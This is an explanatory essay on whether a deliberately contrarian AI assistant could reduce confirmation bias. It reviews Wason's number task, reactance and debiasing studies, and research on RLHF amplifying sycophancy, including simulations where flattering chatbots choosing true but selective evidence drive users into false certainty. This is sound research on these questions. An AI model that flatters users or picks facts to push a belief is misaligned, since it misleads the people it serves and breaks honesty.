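# Can a deliberately contrarian AI assistant counter confirmation bias without provoking resistance?

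## Confirmation bias, resistance and the idea of a contrarian assistant

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since around 1960. It has gained new practical importance with AI assistants, meaning chatbots that run on large language models, because they often agree with the user. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user more than the facts warrant. A person who already favours one answer can now get a fluent second opinion that supports it.

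One proposed remedy is a contrarian assistant, an AI assistant designed to oppose the user's view whether or not the view is right. It would show people counterevidence (facts or arguments against what they believe) that they would not have looked for. But they might hold their view more firmly, stop taking the assistant seriously, or switch to a more agreeable one. To work, the assistant therefore has to make users' beliefs more accurate, avoid provoking resistance, and keep people using it, and it could succeed at one of these while failing at another. Accuracy here means closeness to the truth, so an assistant that argues someone out of a correct belief has changed their mind but left them worse off.

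### Search, interpretation and memory

Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, reviewed the experiments up to that date and treated unwitting selectivity as central to the bias. A lawyer knows when they are building a one-sided case, whereas someone with confirmation bias builds one while believing that they are weighing the evidence. Nickerson also separated a motivated form, in which people protect a belief they want to keep, from an unmotivated form, which appears even in puzzles where people have nothing to gain. Supplying missing information might be enough to correct the unmotivated form, but a person with a belief to protect may treat the same information as an attack.

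Confirmation bias affects how people search for, interpret and remember evidence. They look for cases that would fit their hypothesis and skip those that could disprove it. They also read the same material differently depending on what they expect. Nickerson describes an experiment by Darley and Gross in which two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. Viewers rated her performance above her grade level if they believed she came from a well-off background, and below it if they believed the opposite. When Deanna Kuhn asked children and young adults to recall a favoured theory and the evidence they had seen, they tended to remember the two as fitting together better than they had.

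The review also notes that Perkins and colleagues found people could give reasons against their own position when explicitly asked, but did not do so unprompted. This finding gives the contrarian proposal some of its appeal.

### The 2-4-6 task

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) is the classic demonstration of biased search. Wason showed 29 psychology undergraduates the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that these followed a simple rule. To discover the rule, each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason said whether each set followed it. He asked them to announce the rule only once they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

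One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. After hearing each time that her numbers fit the rule, she wrongly announced that the rule was to add two each time. Her next three announcements were also wrong, and all were variations on "equal steps". She then tried 1-4-9 and found the correct rule, after 17 minutes. A 25-year-old who got it right at the first announcement had begun in much the same way, with 12-24-36 and 8-10-12, but then tried 6-4-2, 2-6-8 and 1-17-23, dropping one feature after another.

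The set 8-10-12 fits both "add two" and the real rule, so a "yes" doesn't show which is correct. A "no" may not help either, since a set like 6-4-2 breaks both rules. A set that violates "add two" and still gets a "yes", such as 1-4-9, refutes it, so opposition helps only if it leads to this kind of test.

Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, 13 made one wrong announcement, nine made two or more, and one announced nothing. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which adapts the task to language models, reports that 21 of the students eventually found the rule. The six who were right first time had tried eight sets on average, while those whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four. Of the 13 who made one wrong announcement, ten found the rule at their next attempt. Being told "that is wrong" therefore seems to have helped a good deal, but the experimenter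 knew the answer and said this only when it was true. Wason remarked that real life offers no such authority.

Some researchers object to reading all this as bias. Norman Wetherick argued in 1962 that the numbers a student tests don't show what the student intended, since 3-5-7 could be chosen to support "add two" or to rule out "even numbers". Wason responded with further analyses and experiments, and Nickerson reports that some participants understood falsification but many did not. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, take a deeper objection from Klayman and Ha, who argue that testing positive cases can be close to the best strategy when the thing one is looking for is rare. The strategy misleads when the hypothesis is narrower than the truth, as it was by design in Wason's task. On this view, a reasonable habit causes harm when the environment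 returns only confirmations, as a sycophantic assistant does.

### Why assistants lean towards agreement

Part of the explanation is a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers, and developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. If raters like being agreed with, the reward model will give higher scores to answers that agree with the user.

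Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a bonus changes behaviour. In their idealized model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high-scoring answers, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose an untrained model endorses a user's false belief half the time, and endorsements score one point higher than corrections. After training, it will endorse the belief 73% of the time with β at 1, and 88% with β at 2. A model that started out endorsing the belief only 2% of the time would rise to about 5% with β at 1. Training amplifies a bias already present in the scores, and the effect is largest where the model was initially unsure.

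*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, they preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries. Some of this preference is harmless, since people ought to prefer agreement when the user is right. But on invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

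That weakens the explanation that people simply reward flattery. The raters and their instructions seem to matter a lot. Training is also not the only source of inappropriate agreement. Adding a matching profile of the user just before the question raised it by about seven points across 14 models.

### The proposal to build disagreeable assistants

Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) made an early and deliberately provocative case for reversing this tendency in *Antagonistic AI*. They complained that ratings capture how a person feels in the moment, which favours the least discomforting answer over the most useful one. As an alternative, they described systems that are disagreeable, critical, interrupting or rude, and distinguished three types of antagonism. In the adversarial type, the system plays against the user, as in a game. Argumentative antagonism opposes the user's beliefs, values or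 ideas, and personal antagonism attacks the user's behaviour, appearance or character. A contrarian assistant needs only the argumentative type and can be perfectly polite.

The support Cai and colleagues offered was exploratory. They wrote prompts and tried them on themselves, including a "Debbie Downer" prompt for harshly criticizing any idea. One of the three researchers found it useful for brainstorming and kept using it. In another trial, one of them got the reply "quitting smoking is a stupid idea" from the model Llama 2. They also ran a two-hour workshop in which 17 people, recruited from university mailing lists and personal networks, invented fictional products, such as a system that steps in when its user is about to overspend on food delivery. They acknowledged that they did not test whether any of this improves people's judgment.

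In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Sarkar (2024) of Microsoft Research wanted to turn "robot secretaries into Socratic gadflies". *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a synthesis of a workshop on tools for thought, listed provocateur, antagonist and coach as established metaphors. It also described work in which students switch an assistant between "Tell me the answer" and "Ask me a question".

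Several quite different designs hide in this literature. Take a user who writes, correctly, that antibiotics do not cure colds:

- A contrarian assistant argues against the statement anyway.
- A candid assistant disagrees only when it judges that the evidence does, so it agrees here and keeps its objection for the user who believes the opposite.
- An assistant that always sets out both sides gives the case for and against, and may lend weight to a side that has almost none.
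- A devil's advocate that the user has asked for attacks the statement too, but the user knows that it is an exercise and can stop it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call strongly challenging a valid claim "inappropriate pushback". A contrarian assistant does this whenever its user is right, so its value depends partly on how often that happens. Cai and colleagues asked for consent, attention to the user's situation and state of mind, a clear framing of what the system is for, and an emergency stop. These conditions make their proposal closer to the requested devil's advocate than to an assistant that objects by default.

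### Four things that people call resistance

Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, point out that a message can fail because people resist it or merely because it is poor. "Resistance" also covers at least four reactions that researchers measure in different ways.

Reactance is the motive to resist a message that seems to threaten one's freedom to decide. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire straight after the message. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a randomized trial with 4,013 participants, used a typical questionnaire. Four items measured the perceived threat ("The message tried to pressure me"), four measured anger and three measured negative thoughts. The anger and negative-thought items made up the reactance score. Machines can also provoke reactance. In *Don't touch that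 dial*, an experiment on changes to smart-thermostat settings, people reported more anger and negative thoughts when the justification for a change was opaque.

A backfire effect occurs when a correction leaves people more convinced of a false claim than they would have been without it. Researchers cannot detect this with a questionnaire about irritation, because the effect concerns belief. They need to compare people who saw the correction with people who did not, and preferably measure beliefs beforehand as well. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* did both, and used several questions for each belief because single questions are often unreliable and earlier work had linked them to apparent backfires.

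People can also resist a message by discounting its source. Fransen and colleagues describe this as taking less effort than arguing back, since one judgment about the speaker is enough to dismiss everything the speaker says. Experimenters measure it by asking how trustworthy, expert or biased the source seems. A user who learns that an assistant objects to everything already has a reason to dismiss its objections.

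Finally, people can stop using the assistant. The best evidence of this is behaviour, such as who drops out, which assistant people choose and who comes back a week later. Many studies instead ask whether participants would use the assistant again, which is weaker evidence. None of the four reactions implies the others, so an irritated user may still accept the correction and a calm one may still leave.

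### Reading the experiments

An experiment by Batista and Griffiths bears directly on this question and is a good introduction to the few statistical ideas that recur in this field. They rebuilt Wason's task around a chatbot running GPT-5.1, with 557 participants and a new rule, "all three numbers must be even". In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Each group used a different chatbot. One always offered sets that fitted the participant's hypothesis, another offered sets that broke the hypothesis but obeyed the rule, a third drew on a fixed list of random even numbers, and a default chatbot had no special instructions about which sets to offer.

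| Chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Mean change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Always against the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Always for the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth chatbot, with instructions to flatter, came in at 11.8%.

A control group receives no treatment, or the ordinary one, and shows what would have happened anyway. Here, the control group uses the default chatbot. Random assignment puts people into groups by chance, so the groups start out alike on average and a later difference is probably due to the treatment. In preregistration, researchers file their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to hunt for a pleasing result afterwards. Batista and Griffiths preregistered their study and listed their departures from the plan, but their most striking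 comparison, between random examples and the default chatbot, was exploratory.

An effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individuals within a group, which makes results from different scales comparable. Confidence changes in the "for" and "against" groups differed by about 30 points, and the standard deviation was about 29, giving an effect size of 1.04. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An effect of 0.2 puts the average treated person ahead of roughly 58% of the control group.

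The results in the table are mixed for a contrarian assistant. Constant disconfirmation beat the default chatbot on the preregistered one-sided test, but the two-sided interval for the difference included zero. It also produced about half as many discoveries as examples chosen without regard to what the participant thought. A plausible reason is that an objection to one hypothesis can fail to rule out similar ones. For example, the set 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but still fits "goes up in equal steps".

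The most informative chatbot may also have had a drawback. Its group, the random-number group, had the most participants missing at the end: 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, against 1.8% in the group whose chatbot always confirmed. This happened even though the task was paid, took five minutes and concerned arbitrary numbers rather than cherished beliefs.

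## What theory predicts when an adviser always objects

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, an objection is evidence that the user is wrong only if the adviser would have been less likely to object had the user been right. When an assistant always objects, the user can therefore learn only from its arguments, not from the fact that it objected. Psychologists also worry that people may resist even a good argument if it feels like pressure or threatens something they want to believe.

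### What an objection is worth

In words, the probability of a claim after some evidence equals its probability beforehand, multiplied by how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, and divided by how probable the evidence is overall. In symbols, with C for the claim and E for the evidence:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E)

Suppose a user is 80% sure of a claim, and a candid adviser objects to 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones. Of 100 claims the user holds this confidently, 80 should be true and 20 false. The adviser objects to 16 of the true claims and 16 of the false ones, so an objection should lower the user's confidence to 50%. The adviser agrees with the other 64 true claims and 4 false ones, so agreement should raise the user's confidence to 64/68, or about 94%.

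If a contrarian assistant objects to all 100 claims and 80 of them are true, a user who knows the assistant always objects should still be 80% sure of each claim after the objection. In Bayes' rule, P(objection | claim is true) and P(objection) both equal 1, so they cancel out. For the same reason, agreement from an assistant that always agrees gives the user no evidence that a claim is true.

A user who mistakes the contrarian assistant for a candid one will lower their confidence to 50% on every claim, including the 80 that were right. One measure of the damage is the squared difference between the user's stated probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), averaged over all the claims. Lower scores are better. A user who stays at 80% scores 0.16, one who listens to the candid adviser scores about 0.12, and one who mistakes the contrarian for a candid adviser scores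 0.25.

That comparison assumes that claims held with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time, and confirmation bias is a reason to doubt this. If only half of them were true, lowering confidence to 50% would be exactly right. When users don't realize that a contrarian assistant always objects, it improves their accuracy on average if fewer than 65% of these claims are true, and does harm if more are. But general advice to be less confident would have the same effect, and the improvement lasts only until users notice that the assistant objects to everything.

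### Why true arguments can still mislead

A contrarian assistant's arguments can be informative even when the fact that it objects is not. Suppose it finds a strong argument against 80% of false claims but only 20% of true ones, and gives a feeble argument otherwise. A strong argument should then lower the user's confidence in a claim from 80% to 50%, and a feeble one should raise it to 94%, just as the candid adviser's agreement did. This works only if the user can tell strong arguments from feeble ones. If a language model can write an equally convincing case against anything, its arguments are as uninformative as its objections.

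Sticking to true facts does not solve the problem, because someone still has to choose which facts to mention. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. The user starts 50% sure that vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are. In each round, the user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. The chatbot looks at two true headlines and reports one. Each headline has a 60% chance of being favourable if vaccines are safe and a 40% chance if they are dangerous.

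A sycophantic chatbot that can report only true headlines picks the one that best supports the opinion the user has just stated. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. When users believed the chatbot was impartial, sycophancy in only a tenth of its replies was enough to make this significantly more common than with a chatbot that was actually impartial.

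A fully sycophantic chatbot can find a favourable headline 84% of the time when the user says "safe", and an unfavourable one 64% of the time when the user says "dangerous". Once the user's confidence in safety falls below about 29%, unfavourable headlines outnumber favourable ones, which tends to lower that confidence further.

Reversing the chatbot's rule gives a truthful contrarian. It finds an unfavourable headline 64% of the time when the user says "safe", and a favourable one 84% of the time when the user says "dangerous". The two effects cancel out when the user is about 71% sure of the truth. A trusting user would hover around that level indefinitely, whereas an impartial chatbot would bring them close to certainty. If the contrarian could also make up headlines, the balance point would be 50% whatever the truth was. So constant opposition keeps this user from growing ever more confident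 in a false belief, but it stops them from ever settling on a true one.

Users can correct for how a chatbot selects evidence if they know its method. Suppose someone is 80% sure of a claim and knows that the chatbot shows the worse of two headlines. After a bad headline, their confidence should fall only to about 75%, compared with 73% if the headline had been chosen at random. After a good one, it should rise to 90%, because neither headline was bad. If the chatbot chose from 20 headlines, the user would learn almost nothing from a bad one, since at least one of the 20 would nearly always be bad, and language models can draw on far more material than that.

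In practice, users have to infer an assistant's policy from the conversation. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who suspected sycophancy and estimated its extent as they talked to a chatbot. These users did better than unsuspecting ones, and when the chatbot was heavily sycophantic, they tended to discount it and stay near their starting belief. But sycophancy still increased the number of delusional spirals, and a truthful sycophant misled these wary users more often than one that invented facts, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. By the same logic, users should soon recognize an assistant that always objects, while one that objects only some of the time could mislead them for longer.

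### Batista and Griffiths's analysis, and its reverse

Batista and Griffiths built a more general model of the same problem. A user sees some initial data, d₀, and settles on a hypothesis, h*. An impartial assistant would supply the next example, d₁, from the real process that generates the data. A sycophantic one draws it from p(d | h*), the examples one would expect if the user's hypothesis were true. The user doesn't realize this and applies Bayes' rule as usual:

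p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

If users pick hypotheses in proportion to how plausible they find them, and each then receives examples made to fit, the population as a whole sees the examples it already expected. Averaged over many users, beliefs therefore stay exactly the same. If 70% favour one rule and 30% another, those shares won't change. Each user, however, keeps seeing examples that suit their own hypothesis and grows surer of it, even without confirmation bias.

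In the model, an assistant does better if it ignores the user's hypothesis, h*, and gives examples from the real process. With enough of these examples, an ideal reasoner will converge on the truth, provided that the truth is among the hypotheses under consideration. When hypotheses are strict rules, as in Wason's number task, a contrarian assistant can help if h* is wrong, because one valid counterexample eliminates it. But if h* is right, no valid counterexample exists, and the assistant has to invent one or present something misleading.

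In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, participants with the opposing chatbot found the rule more often than those whose chatbot always confirmed, but the difference could well be due to chance (p = .143). The group that saw random examples did best, though the researchers did not report a test comparing it directly with the opposing-chatbot group.

The effect on confidence was much clearer. Among participants who never found the rule, confidence fell by an average of 15.8 points with the opposing chatbot and rose by 10.5 with the confirming one. Making people who are wrong less sure of themselves has some value, but there is little sign that the opposing chatbot helped them find the right answer.

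### Reactance: when an objection feels like an order

Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance is about people who, unlike ideal reasoners, get annoyed. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as four steps. People believe that they are free to do or think something, they perceive a threat to that freedom, the threat arouses reactance, and they try to restore the freedom. They may do the forbidden thing, hold the discouraged opinion more firmly, or belittle whoever made the threat.

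A threat to freedom is different from a contradiction, as an early experiment shows. In *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, Sensenig and Brehm (1968) told women students at Duke University that they would write short essays on five issues, and that another student would choose which side to take. Each then received a note assigning her the side she already favoured on the first issue, federal aid to church-run schools. For some, the note politely stated a preference and asked if that was all right. For others, it read "I've decided we will both agree with this", or "disagree", depending on the side she favoured.

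The researchers measured opinions on a 31-point scale before and after the note. Students who received the polite version moved 1.37 points further towards their own side. Those who were ordered to defend their opinion and expected four more orders moved 4.17 points away from it. Students who expected only one order barely moved. The groups rated the note's sender as about equally likable and competent, so dislike of the sender is an unlikely explanation. The study was small, with 30 students in each group, and an earlier one by the same researchers had found no significant effect of expecting further messages.

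If the result holds more widely, an assistant that objects to every message has a problem, because its users know that more objections are coming. But later work on repeated threats is mixed. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a proposed "reactive spiral", in which one threat makes people more sensitive to the next, but also experiments in which people used up their irritation on an earlier threat and were more open to a later message. People may also give up trying to restore a freedom they think they have lost.

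Of the three predictions from Brehm's theory that matter for designing a contrarian assistant, the best supported is that forceful wording provokes resistance. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 33 earlier studies, found a correlation of .20 between controlling language and reactance, which is modest on a scale from −1 to 1. Anger had a correlation of −.23 with persuasion. Multiplying the two gives roughly −.05, which suggests that harsh wording reduces persuasion only slightly by this route. Even this small effect assumes that anger causes people to reject a message and not the other way round.

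The correlations show less persuasion, not a reversal, although Hong Kong Baptist University's announcement, *Ditch the directives*, describes forceful language as driving audiences to do the exact opposite of what they are told. Sensenig and Brehm expected reactance to weaken persuasion more often than it reversed it. The announcement adds that reactance tends to be stronger when a message consists only of text, which is relevant to chatbots. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 samples from health research and also found results broadly in line with the theory, but with significant variation between studies.

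Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested the wording prediction with a chatbot and 158 participants, who imagined making choices such as ordering a burger, fries and coke. A blunt "You should not" produced more reactance and weaker intentions to change than a polite "have you considered". Participants also found the polite chatbot unsurprising and unengaging, so an assistant that uses wording that reduces resistance might still lose some users.

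Reactance theory also predicts more resistance when people notice an intent to persuade. Fransen and colleagues report that a forewarning encourages people to argue back, particularly if they have time to prepare. The Bayesian analysis implies that users need to know an assistant always objects, or they will mistake its objections for honest assessments, but reactance theory implies that telling them may make them defensive. Presenting the objections as an exercise the user controls might avoid this, because the assistant would be testing a view without demanding that anyone give it up.

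Finally, reactance should fall when people feel free to refuse, though the evidence for this is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, combined 52 experiments in which someone made a request, such as for bus fare, and told the other person they were free to refuse. Compliance rose by 0.44 standard deviations on average. In the seven studies with a low risk of bias, the estimate was only 0.11, and the interval around it included zero. Agreeing to a request like this is also very different from accepting that one is wrong.

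The users a contrarian assistant most needs to reach may be the most likely to resist it. Rosenberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which controlling messages provoked the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain beforehand. Among people who felt uncertain, controlling and supportive messages produced similar levels of reactance.

### Defending a belief or following the evidence

Reactance is a response to pressure, but people might also resist a gentle objection because they dislike its conclusion. According to theories of motivated reasoning, people judge evidence partly by whether they want it to be true. Fransen and colleagues describe several ways people do this. Strong supporters of Bill Clinton, for example, responded to the Lewinsky affair by attaching less importance to honesty in a politician and more to intelligence and leadership. Smokers may accept that smoking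 causes cancer but decide that their own risk is low because cancer doesn't run in their family. People can also ignore the objection and rehearse their reasons for what they already think.

If people mostly respond this way, better arguments will achieve little where beliefs matter most. An assistant might win every exchange without changing the user's opinion.

The rival view is that people mostly follow evidence as they understand it, and that their mistakes come from what they have seen and whom they trust. Chandra and colleagues place their work in a line of research showing that even ideal reasoners can become polarized. Trust alone can produce what looks like stubbornness. Suppose the user in the worked example thinks the adviser gets things backwards, objecting to 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, an objection should then raise the user's confidence that the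 claim is true from 80% to 94%.

Neither a backfire effect nor a failure to change one's mind is therefore proof of motivated reasoning. Better evidence would be that people treat equally good arguments from equally trusted sources differently depending on whether they like the conclusion. The Clinton example comes fairly close, because his supporters shifted their standards most when the allegations had become hard to refute. People who merely doubted the allegations should have had less need to change their standards as their doubt disappeared.

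Both views could be right about different beliefs, which would fit Nickerson's distinction between motivated and unmotivated confirmation bias. People who want to be accurate can also look defensive, because those who worry about being fooled examine a message closely and may reject it for good reasons.

### Predictions that experiments can separate

The accounts differ most clearly when experimenters change one feature of an objection and hold the rest constant.

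| What changes | If people mostly follow evidence | If people defend beliefs they value | If pressure causes reactance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger counterevidence | Beliefs move more, even on sensitive topics | Beliefs move little on sensitive topics | Beliefs move more, provided the wording is not controlling |
| More forceful wording | Little change, unless it affects trust | Little change, unless it makes the belief feel under attack | More anger and less persuasion |
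| Telling users that the assistant always objects | Bare objections lose their effect, good arguments keep most of theirs | Users gain an excuse to dismiss unwelcome arguments | More resistance if users see an attempt to persuade them |
| Reminding users that they are free to disagree | Little change | Little change | Less resistance |

To find out whether users end up closer to the truth, experimenters also need participants whose initial beliefs are correct. If users mistake the assistant's objections for its candid opinion, it could lower everyone's confidence by 30 points, as in the worked example, whether or not they were right. Experimenters who recruited only people with false beliefs would count this as a success.

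## Experiments on debiasing: which methods reliably work

Debiasing is any training, instruction or procedure meant to reduce a bias in judgment. The simplest method is to ask people for reasons against their own position, which they seldom offer unprompted. Psychologists call this "consider the opposite". A contrarian assistant would make this request automatically or supply the reasons itself. Researchers have also tried warnings, prizes, videos and computer games, with less consistent results.

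### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared two instructions for reducing confirmation bias, in two experiments with 150 participants. The experiments were about how people interpret new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Telling participants to consider the opposite reduced the bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

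Telling people to be fair made it more obvious what the researchers wanted, so a wish to please them can't easily explain why considering the opposite worked better. A more likely explanation is that most people already think they are being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do, whereas considering the opposite is a specific task. Lord and colleagues also got people to consider the opposite without instructing them to, by using materials that made the other possibility more noticeable. An assistant could do something similar by choosing what to show.

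Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, worked out in more detail why the method might help. They studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just considered, even a random one. Suppose someone asks whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. On their account, the number affects the answer in four steps:

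1. People test whether the price could actually be 40,000 marks.
2. They search their memory for facts that fit, such as that a Mercedes or a BMW costs even more.
3. Because these facts have just come to mind, they are now easier to recall than facts that don't fit.
4. People base their estimate on whatever they recall easily, so it ends up too close to 40,000.

Asking people why a figure such as 40,000 might be wrong brings the missing facts to mind before they settle on an estimate. They don't need to know how biased they are, or in which direction.

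To test this on experts, an experimenter drove a dented ten-year-old Opel to garages and dealerships and asked 60 mechanics and car dealers whether it was worth repairing. He told some of them that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and others about 5,000. He also told half of the experts that a friend considered his figure too low (if it was 2,800) or too high (if it was 5,000), and asked them for reasons why the figure might be wrong. Then he asked all the experts what they thought the car was worth.

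| | Average estimate after hearing 2,800 | Average estimate after hearing 5,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request for objections | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Request for objections | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

The request reduced the gap by two-thirds. But each group had only 15 experts, and the result only just reached statistical significance.

It is also unclear whether the experts became more accurate. Less bias and more accuracy usually go together, but this experiment measured only the bias well. An independent valuer had put the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Objections moved the group that heard 2,800 closer to both figures, but moved the group that heard 5,000 closer to the lower figure and further from the higher one.

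A bigger problem is that listing arguments did not significantly reduce anchoring in a second experiment, with 31 students. They estimated how likely Chancellor Helmut Kohl was to win the next German election and how likely the opposition leader was to become a candidate, each time after comparing the probability with a supposedly random 20% or 80%. Some first listed three arguments for the outcome, others listed three against, and the rest listed none. Arguments for it raised the estimates and arguments against it lowered them, but the gap between estimates made after the high and low anchors did not shrink significantly.

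Listing objections shifted people's judgments toward the objections, whether or not the anchor had pushed them the other way. This helps only when the shift counters an existing error. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that considering the opposite can distort an initially accurate judgment.

Evidence from other tasks also supports considering the opposite. Mussweiler and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people became less overconfident after listing arguments against their own answers. In a 1999 study by Chapman and Johnson, a single reason against the anchor eliminated the anchoring effect. Together these results make the method fairly credible across several biases, but they show its effect only on judgments made minutes later, not whether people keep using it without being prompted.

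### Why asking for more reasons can backfire

In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that asking people for ten counterarguments worked less well than asking for two. Their experiments tested hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The researchers told some students that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had, then asked for either two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won.

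In the second experiment, with 79 students, those who didn't know the outcome gave the eventual winner a 48% chance of winning. Students who knew it had won said they would have given it 58%. Those who also had to list two ways it could have lost said 54%, which was not significantly different. Students who had to list ten came up with more reasons than those who had to list two, but they put the chance at 68%.

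Sanna and colleagues think this happened because people pay attention to how hard the task feels as well as to what they come up with. Someone who struggles to find a tenth way the British could have lost may conclude that there weren't many. The students did find it harder to list ten thoughts, giving it a median difficulty rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for listing two. Most of those asked for ten listed fewer, and the group's average was just under nine.

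A simpler explanation is that people run out of good ideas and start writing down bad ones, which makes the whole case look weak. *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, a follow-up by Sanna and Schwarz, helps separate the two explanations. Participants listed 4 or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased hindsight bias, unless participants blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, in which case the trend was toward less bias. If bad ideas were the whole explanation, what participants blamed for the difficulty shouldn't have made such a difference.

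*Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* also found this backfire when people merely contracted their brow muscles while thinking about alternatives, presumably because frowning feels like effort. The results are consistent, but the original samples were small. They also concern hindsight about wars, games and elections, so the effect on a strongly held belief could be different.

### What changes when a machine supplies the reasons

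A chatbot can produce ten objections in seconds, so the user doesn't have to struggle to think of them. If the feeling of difficulty causes the backfire, reading a list should avoid it. A long list might also make good objections seem plentiful. None of the experiments above tested this, and there are reasons to doubt that it would be a clear improvement.

People can discount the ease of coming up with alternatives as well as the difficulty. Once participants in the follow-up could blame the difficulty on themselves, they stopped treating it as a sign that alternatives were scarce. Users who know that a chatbot can write ten objections to anything might likewise stop treating a long list as a sign that they are wrong.

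People may also hold more firmly to reasons they thought of themselves. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 participants, found that corrections worked less well when people had come up with reasons to support the misinformation. A user who has spent years thinking up reasons for a belief may not give much weight to a list of opposing reasons that took no effort to get. Reasons against the belief might last longer if users came up with them themselves, although the meta-analysis doesn't establish that.

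The car experiment suggests another advantage of having people come up with objections themselves. The experts gave an average of 2.67 reasons why 5,000 marks was too high, but only 1.33 why 2,800 was too low. Mussweiler and colleagues think this is because the lower figure seemed more reasonable. If so, the number of objections gave some information about how wrong the figure was. A language model that always returns five objections removes this information, unless it also rates their strength.

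An assistant could copy the experimenter's method by mentioning that an estimate might be too high, asking the user for one or two reasons why, and adding a fact only if the user has missed something important. This keeps the task easy enough to avoid the backfire and leaves the user in charge of the argument. It would work poorly for people who know too little about the subject to think of an objection, though they may most need to hear one.

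### Training by game and video

Prompts work on one judgment at a time, while training aims to teach people to catch the bias themselves. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested a 30-minute video and a computer game lasting about an hour, both of which covered confirmation bias and two other biases. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence agencies' research funder, funded the work.

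In the game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, players look for a missing neighbour and make decisions that tend to bring out the biases. After each level, experts explain the biases, and players see how biased their decisions were and work through practice problems. In one type of problem, a cake turns out well after the baker replaces the usual ingredients with margarine, honey and brown flour. To test whether the honey was responsible, many people would bake another cake with honey. The game teaches them to leave the honey out and keep everything else the same. The video explains the biases and suggests remedies, but offers no practice or feedback.

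Of the 278 people recruited in Pittsburgh, 243 completed the laboratory session and 196 the online test eight weeks later. The effect sizes for confirmation bias compare the same people before and after training:

| Training | Straight afterwards | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Video | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The main weakness is that there was no untrained group, so part of the improvement could come from taking a similar test for the second or third time, although the researchers used different versions. They assigned people at random to the game or the video, which makes the game's advantage more trustworthy than either group's improvement on its own. But the game took twice as long, so its advantage may not be due entirely to practice and feedback. In a second experiment, on other biases, the video reduced anchoring as much as the game did.

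The video group improved more at recognizing biases, but the game group improved more in its own judgments. On a recognition test scored from 0 to 100, the video group rose from 35 to 69 and the game group from 36 to 59. An assistant that explains confirmation bias may therefore leave users better at recognizing it than at resisting it.

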